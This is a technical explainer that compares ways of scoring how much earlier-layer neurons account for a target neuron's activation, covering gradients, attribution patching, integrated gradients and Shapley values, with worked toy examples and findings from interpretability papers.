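# Relevance scores for tracing a neuron's activation to neurons in earlier layers: gradient, sensitivity, statistical and Shapley methods compared

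## What is being scored, and why the choice of score matters

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small units that take in numbers from below and put out a single number, their activation. A relevance score measures how far one neuron accounts for the activation of another neuron higher up. Researchers who study how trained networks work use these scores to draw dependency graphs: the nodes are neurons, and an edge joins two neurons if the score between them passes some selection rule. (The name also has a different use. In the graphs of Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, an edge means that one neuron logically implies another.)

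The target neuron is the neuron whose activation is being explained, and the source neurons are the neurons in earlier layers that receive scores. The scores fall into five families: gradients, methods that divide an activation into parts, silencing tests, statistics over many inputs, and Shapley values, which come from game theory. Different families can give quite different scores to the same pair of neurons, and so produce quite different graphs of the same network.

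### Neurons, weights and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which the network learned in training, adds up the products and then adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + β

A fixed activation function f turns z into the activation f(z). One common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The nonlinearity means that the effect of one source can depend on the values of the others, which causes most of the problems with relevance scores.

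The gradient of a target with respect to a source is the rate at which the target's activation changes for a very small change in the source's activation. If the source feeds the target directly, the gradient is w·f′(z), the weight times the slope of the activation function at the target's current pre-activation. If the source reaches the target by several routes, the gradient is the product of the weights and slopes along each route, summed over all routes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, computes the gradients for all of a target's sources in a single backward pass, so they take little compute.

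What counts as one neuron depends on the network. In image networks, a neuron is usually a whole feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces across the picture. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, most work on individual neurons treats each hidden unit of the feedforward blocks (also called MLPs) as a neuron and measures it after the activation function. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, offers this definition as its finer-grained option.

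Transformers add another complication because their neurons do not feed the next layer directly. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks take their input from this stream and add their output back to it, so the stream is a running sum of everything computed so far. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the stream has 768 numbers per token, and by the twelfth and last layer, 33,792 neurons in earlier layers have added to them.

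A bit of algebra undoes the pile-up, as Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, show. Each source neuron s adds to the stream a fixed output vector uₛ multiplied by its activation cₛ. The target has a vector w of input weights. The dot product ⟨w, uₛ⟩ (multiply matching entries and add) then plays the part of the weight between the two neurons, however many layers lie between them:

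z = (Σ cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩) / Z + β

The sum includes all earlier neurons, as well as attention outputs, embeddings and biases. The divisor Z comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. Z depends on all the sources, so it is the only part of the formula that is not a plain weighted sum. Knittel and Pfister hold Z fixed at its value from the actual run.

### From scores to a graph

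The usual procedure is to pick a target, score every candidate source, keep the strongest ones, and repeat with each of those as a target until reaching the inputs. The resulting graph is a hypothesis. An intervention can test it by silencing some neurons (replacing their activations with a reference value such as zero or their average), rerunning the later computation, and checking whether the target behaves as the graph implies.

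The loop's first step can use any score that ranks the neurons in a layer. *Rank Projection Trees for Multilevel Neural Network Interpretation* (Warrell, Mohsen and Gerstein, 2018) makes this explicit. It builds a tree with the network's output neuron as the root. A ranking function orders all the neurons in the layer below by their score for the root, and the top B and bottom B neurons become its children. The top ones should raise the target neuron's activation when their own activation goes up, and the bottom ones should lower it. Each child then becomes the target, and the ranking repeats one layer down. A neuron can appear on several branches, so the method yields overlapping groups of inputs. This suited Warrell and colleagues, who were looking for genes that act together.

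Warrell and colleagues used about the simplest ranking available, the signed weight between two neurons, with B = 2. A network with two hidden layers then gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths from the output to the inputs. They trained such networks to distinguish people with schizophrenia from controls using gene activity in postmortem brain tissue. At every layer, the gene groups from the tree contained more genes with independent links to the disease than groups from randomly ranked trees did (p = 0.012 at the output, below 0.0001 elsewhere). Ranking the inputs by the size of the output's gradient did no better than the random trees (p = 0.78). This doesn't show that weights are a better score than gradients, because the gradient ranking went straight from output to inputs without building a tree, so the two methods differed in more than the score. Warrell and colleagues left a proper comparison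 of ranking functions to future work.

Later systems use other scores. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also works downward from the output neuron for a class of images. It scores sources with integrated gradients (a gradient averaged over a range of activations), keeps a fixed number per target, and checks that the sources with large scores are also the ones whose removal most changes which image patches excite the target. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) works upward from a neuron that responds unusually strongly to one picture, silencing it and measuring how much the activations of neurons in the next layer drop. It connects two neurons only if both the size of the drop and the overlap between the images that activate them most exceed set thresholds. For a picture of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits, including one for flags and one for clocks.

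*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. The researchers looked for the neurons that let Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, match a verb to its subject. They scored all the neurons, kept the highest, set the rest to their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form survived. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of learned features, the units that many researchers prefer because they are easier to interpret. Then they changed only the score, to RelP, which sends one backward pass through a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons now preserved nearly all of the preference, and the gap to the learned features closed. Integrated gradients alone would have made neurons look like a worse unit of analysis than they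 are. These scores were for the model's output rather than for a hidden neuron, but the scoring step is the same.

### Direct and total effects, one input and many

Two scores can also disagree because one measures a source's direct effect on the target, which passes through no other neuron, while the other measures its total effect, which includes every route. Suppose B feeds O with weight 3 and A with weight 2, A feeds O with weight −1, and there are no activation functions. Raising B by one unit raises O by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through A, so the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1.

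A plain gradient mixes direct and indirect effects, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, so its method blocks the indirect routes during the backward pass. This is usually the right choice for a graph. If the edge from B to O carried the total effect, the route through A would count twice, once in that edge and once in the edges that touch A. Scoring only adjacent layers does not avoid the problem in a transformer, because the residual stream connects a neuron in layer 2 directly to a neuron in layer 20. Which effects count as direct also depends on which units are nodes in the graph. If A is not a node, the route through it becomes part of B's direct effect. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) makes this point about graphs at every level of detail, from whole attention heads down to neurons.

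Scores also differ in how many inputs they cover. A one-input score explains the target's activation on a particular sentence or picture, while a many-input score describes what the target depends on in general across a dataset. Kwon and colleagues' silencing score is of the first kind and Knittel and Pfister's is of the second. Cao and colleagues' method falls in between because it adds up scores over the image patches that excite the target most.

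A useful score has to take activations into account, from one input or from many. The weights alone are the same for every input, and they can be large even for connections that never have any effect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the weights between learned features in a small language model and found that two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which they call interference.

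### The case in which the scores agree

If the target is just a weighted sum plus a bias, t = Σ wᵢxᵢ + β, and a source counts as absent when its activation is zero, then the main one-input scores all give a source the same value.

- Gradient times activation: the gradient with respect to source i is wᵢ everywhere, so the score is wᵢxᵢ.
- Integrated gradients: this method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual activations and multiplies by the distance xᵢ − 0. The average of a constant is the constant, and the score is again wᵢxᵢ.
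- Silencing: with xᵢ set to zero, the sum loses the term wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes.
- Shapley values: these average what source i adds when it joins a group of sources already present. It adds wᵢxᵢ to any group whatever, so the average is wᵢxᵢ.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that the first three are equal to each other and to two methods that divide an activation into parts. The Shapley case is a corollary in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the average as the reference and assumes independent inputs, which gives wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the average of source i.

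The gradient alone, without the multiplication, does not share this agreement. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there earns more. Gradient times activation ranks the first higher because most of the final money came from it. Both rankings are correct, but the one from gradient times activation accounts for an activation the target already has.

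So the families of scores differ for only a few reasons. When f is nonlinear, its gradient varies from point to point, and the effect of removing a source depends on which others are present. Scores also depend on the reference value. For example, a source with weight 2 that equals 5 on every input scores 10 against a reference of zero and 0 against its own average. Finally, the simple formula requires that replacing a source with its reference value leave the other sources unchanged. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses a different kind of Shapley value, which fills in absent inputs with the values expected given the present ones. For this kind, the simple formula fails even for a linear model whenever inputs are correlated.

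The last is averaging over inputs. Squaring the linear score against the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. Averaging the squares over many inputs then gives wᵢ²·Var(xᵢ), the squared weight times the variance of the source. Apart from the normalising divisor, this is the score that Knittel and Pfister use, so a statistic that looks unrelated to gradients or silencing is in fact related to both.

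Some real networks come close to the linear case. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with 87.3% accuracy. All the methods they compared were equivalent on it, because each word contributed about the same regardless of its neighbours. Deeper networks are not this close to linear, but one can construct a linear case by explaining the pre-activation and holding the remaining nonlinear steps fixed. Ameisen and colleagues do this by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt. Each edge is then the source's activation times a weight, and the incoming edges add up to the target's pre-activation. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why they came out as they did. It also does not determine what a source contributed to the target's activation, which is a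 nonlinear function of the pre-activation.

### Two targets that pull the scores apart

A small example shows the disagreements. Three sources, *a*, *b* and *c*, are in the same layer, so changing one does not change the others. On each input, *a* and *b* are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. On every input, *c* has the same value as *a*, but its weight to both targets is zero.

The first target, *t*, takes 2*a* + *b* and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Anything above 1 becomes 1, so either source is enough to switch *t* fully on. The second target is *u* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which needs both. The four equally likely inputs give these activations:

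| *a* | *b* | *c* | *t* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input to explain is the top row, *a* = *b* = 1, and the reference value is zero. Both targets are 0 when all sources are at the reference and 1 on this input. If a score is complete, the scores of all sources add up to the difference between these two values, which is 1 for each target.

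For *t*, the table gives no reason to prefer *a* to *b*, since swapping their columns leaves *t* unchanged. The weights do give a reason, because *a* counts double before the clipping. One could also argue that both should score 0, since *t* would stay at 1 if either one were removed alone. For *u*, removing either source removes the whole activation, so each seems to deserve a score of 1, but there is only a total of 1 to share. Observing the activations alone can't distinguish *c* from *a*, but the weight of *c* shows that it contributes nothing.

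## Gradient scores, which measure a local rate of change

Gradients are popular largely because they take little compute. Testing sources by intervention requires a new run for each one, while a single backward pass from the target gives a gradient for every source. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, counting each neuron separately at every token.

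Multiplying the gradient by the size of a change gives a first-order prediction of how an intervention of that size would affect the target. This is a better argument for gradient scores than the small amount of compute they need. The prediction can be wrong, but researchers can check it, and they now know a fair amount about when it fails.

### From a slope to a predicted intervention

Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution. It suits questions about small changes, such as how to alter a picture imperceptibly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For a dependency graph, we usually need to know the effect of a large change, in which the source goes from its actual activation to its reference value.

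Let T(x) be the target's activation as a function of one source's activation x, and let x′ be the reference value. If T is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

T(x′) = T(x) + (x′ − x)·T′(x) + ½(x′ − x)²·T″(ξ)

where T′ is the slope, T″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and ξ is some point between x and x′. Dropping the last term leaves the prediction:

T(x′) − T(x) ≈ (x′ − x)·T′(x)

If the reference value is zero, the right-hand side is −x·T′(x), so the target should fall by x·T′(x), a score called gradient times activation. If x′ is the source's activation on a second input, the formula is called attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, an intervention that copies one activation from the second run into the first. In one pair of prompts that Kramár and colleagues used, the first asks for Barcelona's country and the second for Beijing's. Giving a neuron its Beijing value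 in the Barcelona run shows how much that neuron matters to the answer "Spain". Attribution patching estimates this for all neurons at once, using two forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), one per prompt, and one backward pass.

Most of this work takes the model's output as the target. The formula is the same if T is a hidden neuron, but each additional target needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues run these passes sequentially and report that this uses the hardware inefficiently.

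The error from the dropped term grows with the square of the change and with the curvature of T. The prediction should work well for single neurons, because changing one moves the rest of the network only a little. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about whole layers. Even so, curvature can cause large errors. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared predicted with measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and they judged the predictions to be too large by about a factor of two. They then took one outlier and moved its value gradually from the first run's to the second's. The effect levelled off, so the slope at the start overstated the total effect.

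### A cross-layer score for image networks

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, used a form of gradient times activation between neighbouring layers of image networks. A neuron there is a whole feature map, so the target has many activations at once and no single number to differentiate. They took the norm of the map, the square root of its summed squares. For a source m and a target n in the next layer, the score on one image is

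|aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

and they averaged it over images of one concept. Differentiating the norm gives most weight to the places in the picture where the target is strongly active.

The method then picks k neurons per layer, starting in the lowest layer with those that have the largest total score for the layer above. In each following layer, it picks the k neurons with the largest total score from the neurons already chosen in the layer below. It then sweeps down and up through the layers, reselecting neurons each time, until the selection stops changing. It selects each neuron by the sum of its scores with its chosen neighbours and doesn't test individual edges.

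With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered every neuron of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit consists of a car detector and the wheel, window and car-body detectors that feed it. The method also added other neurons that respond to cars.

Rajaram and colleagues also ran a silencing test on a network trained to classify pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat with pajamas. They cut the paths between the first two layers of a concept's circuit and measured accuracy on the classes containing that concept. Accuracy fell most when they chose the circuit by the cross-layer score. It fell less when they chose the most active neurons, and negligibly when they chose the neurons with the largest weights or chose at random. Apparently, some neurons are very active but have little effect on later neurons, and the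 gradient factor filters them out. Because the test measured class predictions, it supports the chosen group of neurons more than any particular edge between them. Kwon and colleagues, who discuss this method as a forerunner of their own, silence neurons and measure the drop in the next layer directly.

Scores vary so much from one input to another that averaging over inputs makes a large difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two gradient-based methods to extract a circuit of individual neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of all the circuits. On most tasks, silencing these recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than silencing a random set of the same size, so the scores are not just noise. It is harder to say how much of the variation is noise and how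 much comes from the model using different neurons for different examples.

### Scoring edges and blocking indirect routes

Syed and colleagues apply attribution patching to edges instead of nodes. The nodes in their graphs are attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an edge carries one node's output to another through the residual stream. Edge attribution patching estimates how the model's output would change if a single edge carried its value from the second run. It multiplies the change in the source node's output by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the target node's input. They take absolute values, average over many prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the highest scores. Scoring all the edges again takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

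Gradient scores are uninformative when the quantity being differentiated is at a minimum in the unmodified run, because its gradient there is zero. For example, an earlier method measured the effect of an edge by how far the model's output distribution moved from the original one. That distance is zero in the unmodified run and can never be negative, so a gradient score based on it would be 0 for every edge. Scoring a hidden neuron by the squared change in its activation would cause the same problem.

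In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues work out the case in which the nodes are single neurons. In the notation used earlier for transformers, with primes for the second run and M for the measure of the output, the score of the edge from s to T is

(cₛ′ − cₛ) · ⟨w, uₛ⟩/Z · f′(z) · ∂M/∂T

if one holds the normalising divisor Z fixed. Leaving off the last factor gives the first-order effect of the source on the target neuron itself. The last factor is the target's own effect on the output.

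In this formula, the factors Z, f′(z) and ∂M/∂T are the same for all sources of a given target at a given token. On a single input, the order of a target's direct sources by absolute score therefore depends only on (cₛ′ − cₛ)·⟨w, uₛ⟩, unless one of the shared factors is zero. The slope of the activation function, f′(z), matters when one compares edges into different targets or averages over inputs. This holds for neurons that apply f to one weighted sum. Neurons in many newer models, including Llama, multiply two such sums together, so the order can also depend on other factors.

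The number of edges is a practical obstacle. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which makes about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Storing one weight for each pair takes 11 times as much space as all the feedforward weights of the model. In practice, researchers score the neurons first and then score only the edges between the neurons they keep. For example, *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that draws such graphs and describes them in words, backpropagates from the model's top next-token scores and keeps the neurons above a threshold. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons. They also rescaled each edge by dividing the source's score for the target by the target's activation and multiplying by the target's score for the output. The result estimates how much of the output depends on that edge.

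An edge should normally represent only the direct effect, but an ordinary gradient also includes indirect effects. In the earlier example, B reaches O both directly and through A. A stop-gradient at A removes the indirect effect by treating A's activation as a constant during the backward pass. B's gradient then changes from 1, the total effect, to 3, the direct effect. This matches an intervention that changes B while holding A at its original activation.

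To measure only direct effects in a transformer, one places stop-gradients on the feedforward layers between source and target. Arora and colleagues used RelP to compute edges for Llama 3.1 8B with and without these stop-gradients. Circuits built from the edges computed with stop-gradients preserved more of the model's behaviour at the same size.

### Anthropic's frozen-model graphs

Attribution patching remains an approximation because the path from source to target contains nonlinear steps. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in the graphs they published in 2025 by freezing the divisor Z and the attention patterns, which are the weights each head uses to add up vectors from other tokens. With these fixed, dividing by Z is multiplication by a constant and each head computes a sum with constant weights, so both steps are linear. The feedforward blocks between source and target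 are still nonlinear, but their units are themselves nodes of the graph, so a stop-gradient blocks the routes through them.

In the frozen model, the target's pre-activation is a fixed weighted sum of the source activations. Its slope is constant, so T″ is zero and the Taylor prediction has no error, however large the change. Source activation times gradient is therefore exact for this model.

The nodes in these graphs are learned features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feedforward blocks with few active units. The part of those outputs it fails to reproduce is represented by error nodes, which have no incoming edges. They note that the same steps work with the model's own neurons. Other groups have since built their own versions, which according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, include the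 Circuit Tracer library, which covers Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and a separate library from EleutherAI. The company Goodfire used its own implementation to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

Freezing attention can hide a source's role. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". They suspect that the word affects the answer mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. Interventions in their study would not reveal such an influence either, because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

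Freezing the divisor can also make predictions worse. If a source's output vector points in the same direction as the whole stream, raising the source makes the stream longer, but the real divisor grows with it and the normalised stream stays the same. In the frozen model, the target would change. In a toy network that only normalises its input, Kramár and colleagues found that freezing the divisor usually made predictions worse when the new vector was close to the old one, and generally improved them when the two were more than 60 degrees apart. Changing one neuron barely turns the stream, so for single neurons the frozen score is likely to predict the effect of the real intervention slightly less well than the ordinary gradient, even though it is exact for the frozen model.

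Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the frozen model departs from the real one by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded over further layers. The influence of one feature on another over all routes in the graph still correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of silencing the first feature. The graphs seem good enough for finding candidates, but confirming them takes an intervention.

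### The two small targets, and saturation

In the earlier example, *t* clips 2*a* + *b* to the range from 0 to 1, and *u* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). On the input *a* = *b* = 1, the pre-activation of *t* is 3, where the clipping function has slope 0. Gradient times activation therefore gives both *a* and *b* a score of 0, although *t* has its maximum activation of 1. The pre-activation of *u* is 1, where the slope is 1. Both sources have weight 1 and activation 1, so each scores 1. These scores add up to 2, although the activation of *u* is 1, because they leave out the bias of −1. Source *c* has weight 0 and correctly scores 0 for both targets.

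These scores all correctly predict the effect of silencing a single source, which lowers *u* but leaves *t* unchanged. They give wrong predictions only when one adds them to estimate the effect of silencing both sources. The sums predict that *t* will lose nothing and *u* will lose 2, but each loses 1.

Scoring the pre-activation, as the frozen-model graphs do, gives *a* and *b* scores of 2 and 1 for *t*. This brings the sources back into the graph and ranks them by how much they contribute to the pre-activation. But the scores add up to 3, and the clipping discards everything above 1.

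True saturation occurs on another input, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The pre-activation of *t* is now 2, still in the flat region, so *a* again scores 0. This time the prediction is false, because without *a* the target drops from 1 to 0. The slope at the actual activation contains no information about the steep part of the function that the intervention crosses.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure mostly in attention. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so when one token receives nearly all the weight, a small change to the numbers that determine the weights has hardly any effect, even though a large change can redirect the attention completely. Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all of a model's attention heads takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

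They propose the same kind of repair for edges between neurons. It uses the first-order prediction only for the target's pre-activation, then applies the activation function to the result. On the input *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, silencing *a* lowers the pre-activation from 2 to 0, and clipping 0 gives 0, so the predicted loss is 1, which is correct. When the nodes are single neurons, the repair adds no multiplications to the edge calculation, so there is little reason to leave it out. But on the input *a* = *b* = 1, it still gives both sources of *t* a score of 0, because silencing either one alone does not change *t*'s activation.

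### Cancellation between routes

A gradient over all routes can also be close to zero because two large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 10 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −9.9 and the estimated total becomes 0.1, which makes the neuron look ten times less important than it is.

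AtP\* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives 0. For the same neuron in a 12-layer network, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum is 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The neuron is no longer overlooked, though its score equals the true total only by coincidence.

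In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose scores had been far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with an indirect effect cancelling most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, possibly two indirect effects that opposed each other. The problem depends heavily on the prompt. For neurons scored over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching, without GradDrop's additional passes.

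They also leave GradDrop out of their procedure for edges. If each edge carries only a direct effect, opposing routes appear in the graph as separate edges, so they can't cancel within a single score. Averaging signed scores over inputs can still cause cancellation if a source raises the target on some inputs and lowers it on others. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents this.

### Bounding what the scores have missed

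Researchers can easily remove false positives by intervening on the highest-scoring neurons one by one and dropping those that have little effect. This check misses neurons whose scores are wrongly low, and intervening on every neuron would make the gradient unnecessary. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate how large a missed effect could be.

Their diagnostic draws many random subsets of neurons, including each neuron with a small probability (they tried 1% and 3%). It patches all the neurons in a subset together and records the effect on the output. To estimate a neuron's individual effect, it takes the average effect of the subsets that contain the neuron and subtracts the average effect of those that do not. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of every neuron outside the top group. In their experiments, the top group was the 1,024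 neurons or attention components with the highest AtP\* scores. More samples tighten the bound.

The estimate assumes that effects roughly add up. If neurons interact in pairs, its bias is p times the sum of a neuron's interactions with all the others, so p has to be small. The bound also covers only the effect of changing one neuron at a time. On the input *a* = *b* = 1, that effect is 0 for both sources of *t*, so even a perfect bound would not reveal that the graph leaves an active neuron without sources.

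## Scores that divide an activation into parts

A graph built from gradients can leave an active neuron without sources, as it does for *t* on the input *a* = *b* = 1. Some researchers therefore start from completeness, the principle that an explanation of an activation should account for all of it.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a method that gave the whole activation to one randomly chosen source would satisfy it. The two main methods for dividing the activation are integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a range of activations, and relevance propagation, which divides a neuron's activation in proportion to what each source adds to the neuron's weighted sum.

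### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's output by its inputs, but the formula works between any two layers. Let F(x) be the target's activation as a function of the activations x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in a lower layer, and let x′ be their reference values. The score of source i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

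As α rises from 0 to 1, all the sources move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual ones. The integral is the average gradient along this line. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is 2 and the reference is 0. The function levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero, but the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path. The average is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f.

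The proof of completeness needs only the chain rule. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the target's activation part of the way along the line. Its slope is

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of all the scores on the right. This equality still holds for functions with kinks, such as ReLU, if the path crosses the kinks only at isolated points. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the exception of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient does not exist anywhere on this path because x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

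In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient computations, Cao and colleagues use 50 steps, and Arora and colleagues use 10. Comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) is a quick way to check whether there are enough steps.

If the sources feed the target directly, no numerical integration is necessary. The target is then f(z), where z is a weighted sum plus a bias, and z moves at a constant speed from its reference value z′ to its actual value. The score becomes

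IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

The fraction is the average slope of the activation function between z′ and z. Like f′(z) in the gradient score, it is the same for every source, so on a single input, integrated gradients rank the direct sources of such a target as the gradient score does, unless the slope at z is zero. Integrated gradients change the total divided among the sources, which matters for saturated targets and for comparing edges into different targets. The rankings can differ when more than one nonlinear step separates the source from the target.

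In the running example, the pre-activation of *t* rises from 0 to 3 and *t* rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1/3. Source *a*, with weight 2, scores 2/3, and source *b* scores 1/3. The pre-activation of *u* rises from −1 to 1 and *u* rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1/2 and *a* and *b* each score 1/2. Source *c* scores 0 for both targets. On the input *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the gradient score of *a* for *t* is wrongly 0, this method gives a score of 1.

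These scores do not predict the effect of silencing a single source. Without *a*, the activation of *t* would stay at 1 although *a* scores 2/3, and *u* would lose its whole activation although *a* scores only 1/2. The split for *t* also depends on activations between 0 and 1, which the network never produces in this example because *a* and *b* are always either 0 or 1. The score of *a* is higher because setting *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 0 would already switch *t* fully on, whereas setting *b* to 0.5 and *a* to 0 would switch it only half on.

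### What the axioms determine

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow down the possible divisions with axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have. Besides completeness, they used three:

- Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the same function, the scores are the same.
- Linearity: if a target is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.
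- Dummy: a source on which the target does not mathematically depend scores zero.

All path methods have these properties. A path method integrates the gradient along a route, not necessarily straight, from the reference to the actual activations. For *u*, one could first raise *a* from 0 to 1 and then raise *b*. *u* does not change until *b* starts to rise, so *b* scores 1 and *a* scores 0. Raising *b* first gives the opposite result. Both divisions are complete, and so is any average of them.

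Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy the axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also gives equal scores to sources with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to both claims. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which also extends the method to internal neurons, states that other single-path methods satisfying all the axioms are easy to construct, although they are less simple.

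Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no source may have a negative score if moving the sources towards their actual values can never lower the target. For smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average over paths on which no source reverses direction. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable sources equally and whose scores don't depend on the units or zero point used to measure a source.

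Shapley values are also averages over such paths, so the choice between them and integrated gradients depends on the extra axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole activation to x₁, because it is the smaller of the two all along the line, and Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the later proofs, which derive integrated gradients from several sets of axioms. These proofs strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

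### Using the method inside a network

The first version for hidden neurons was conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. The network's input moves in a straight line from its reference to its actual value, and the activation y of the hidden neuron changes as it does so. The neuron's conductance is

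∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that conductance is equivalent to a path method, which greatly reduced the computation it needs. The path is the curve that the hidden layer's activations follow as the input changes, so the network produces every activation on it for some input, even if that input is only a faded picture. Conductance was meant for the network's output, but F can also be a hidden neuron in a later layer.

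Arora and colleagues point out that later variants are less accurate. One of them, IG-inputs, averages the gradient over the steps and then multiplies by the neuron's total change, which ignores how much the neuron changed at each step. Suppose a source y stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and the target is min(y, 0.5). The target follows y until it reaches 0.5, three quarters of the way along the path, and then stays there. Conductance is 0.5, the target's actual change. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient, 0.75, by y's total change, 1, and so overstates the contribution by 50%.

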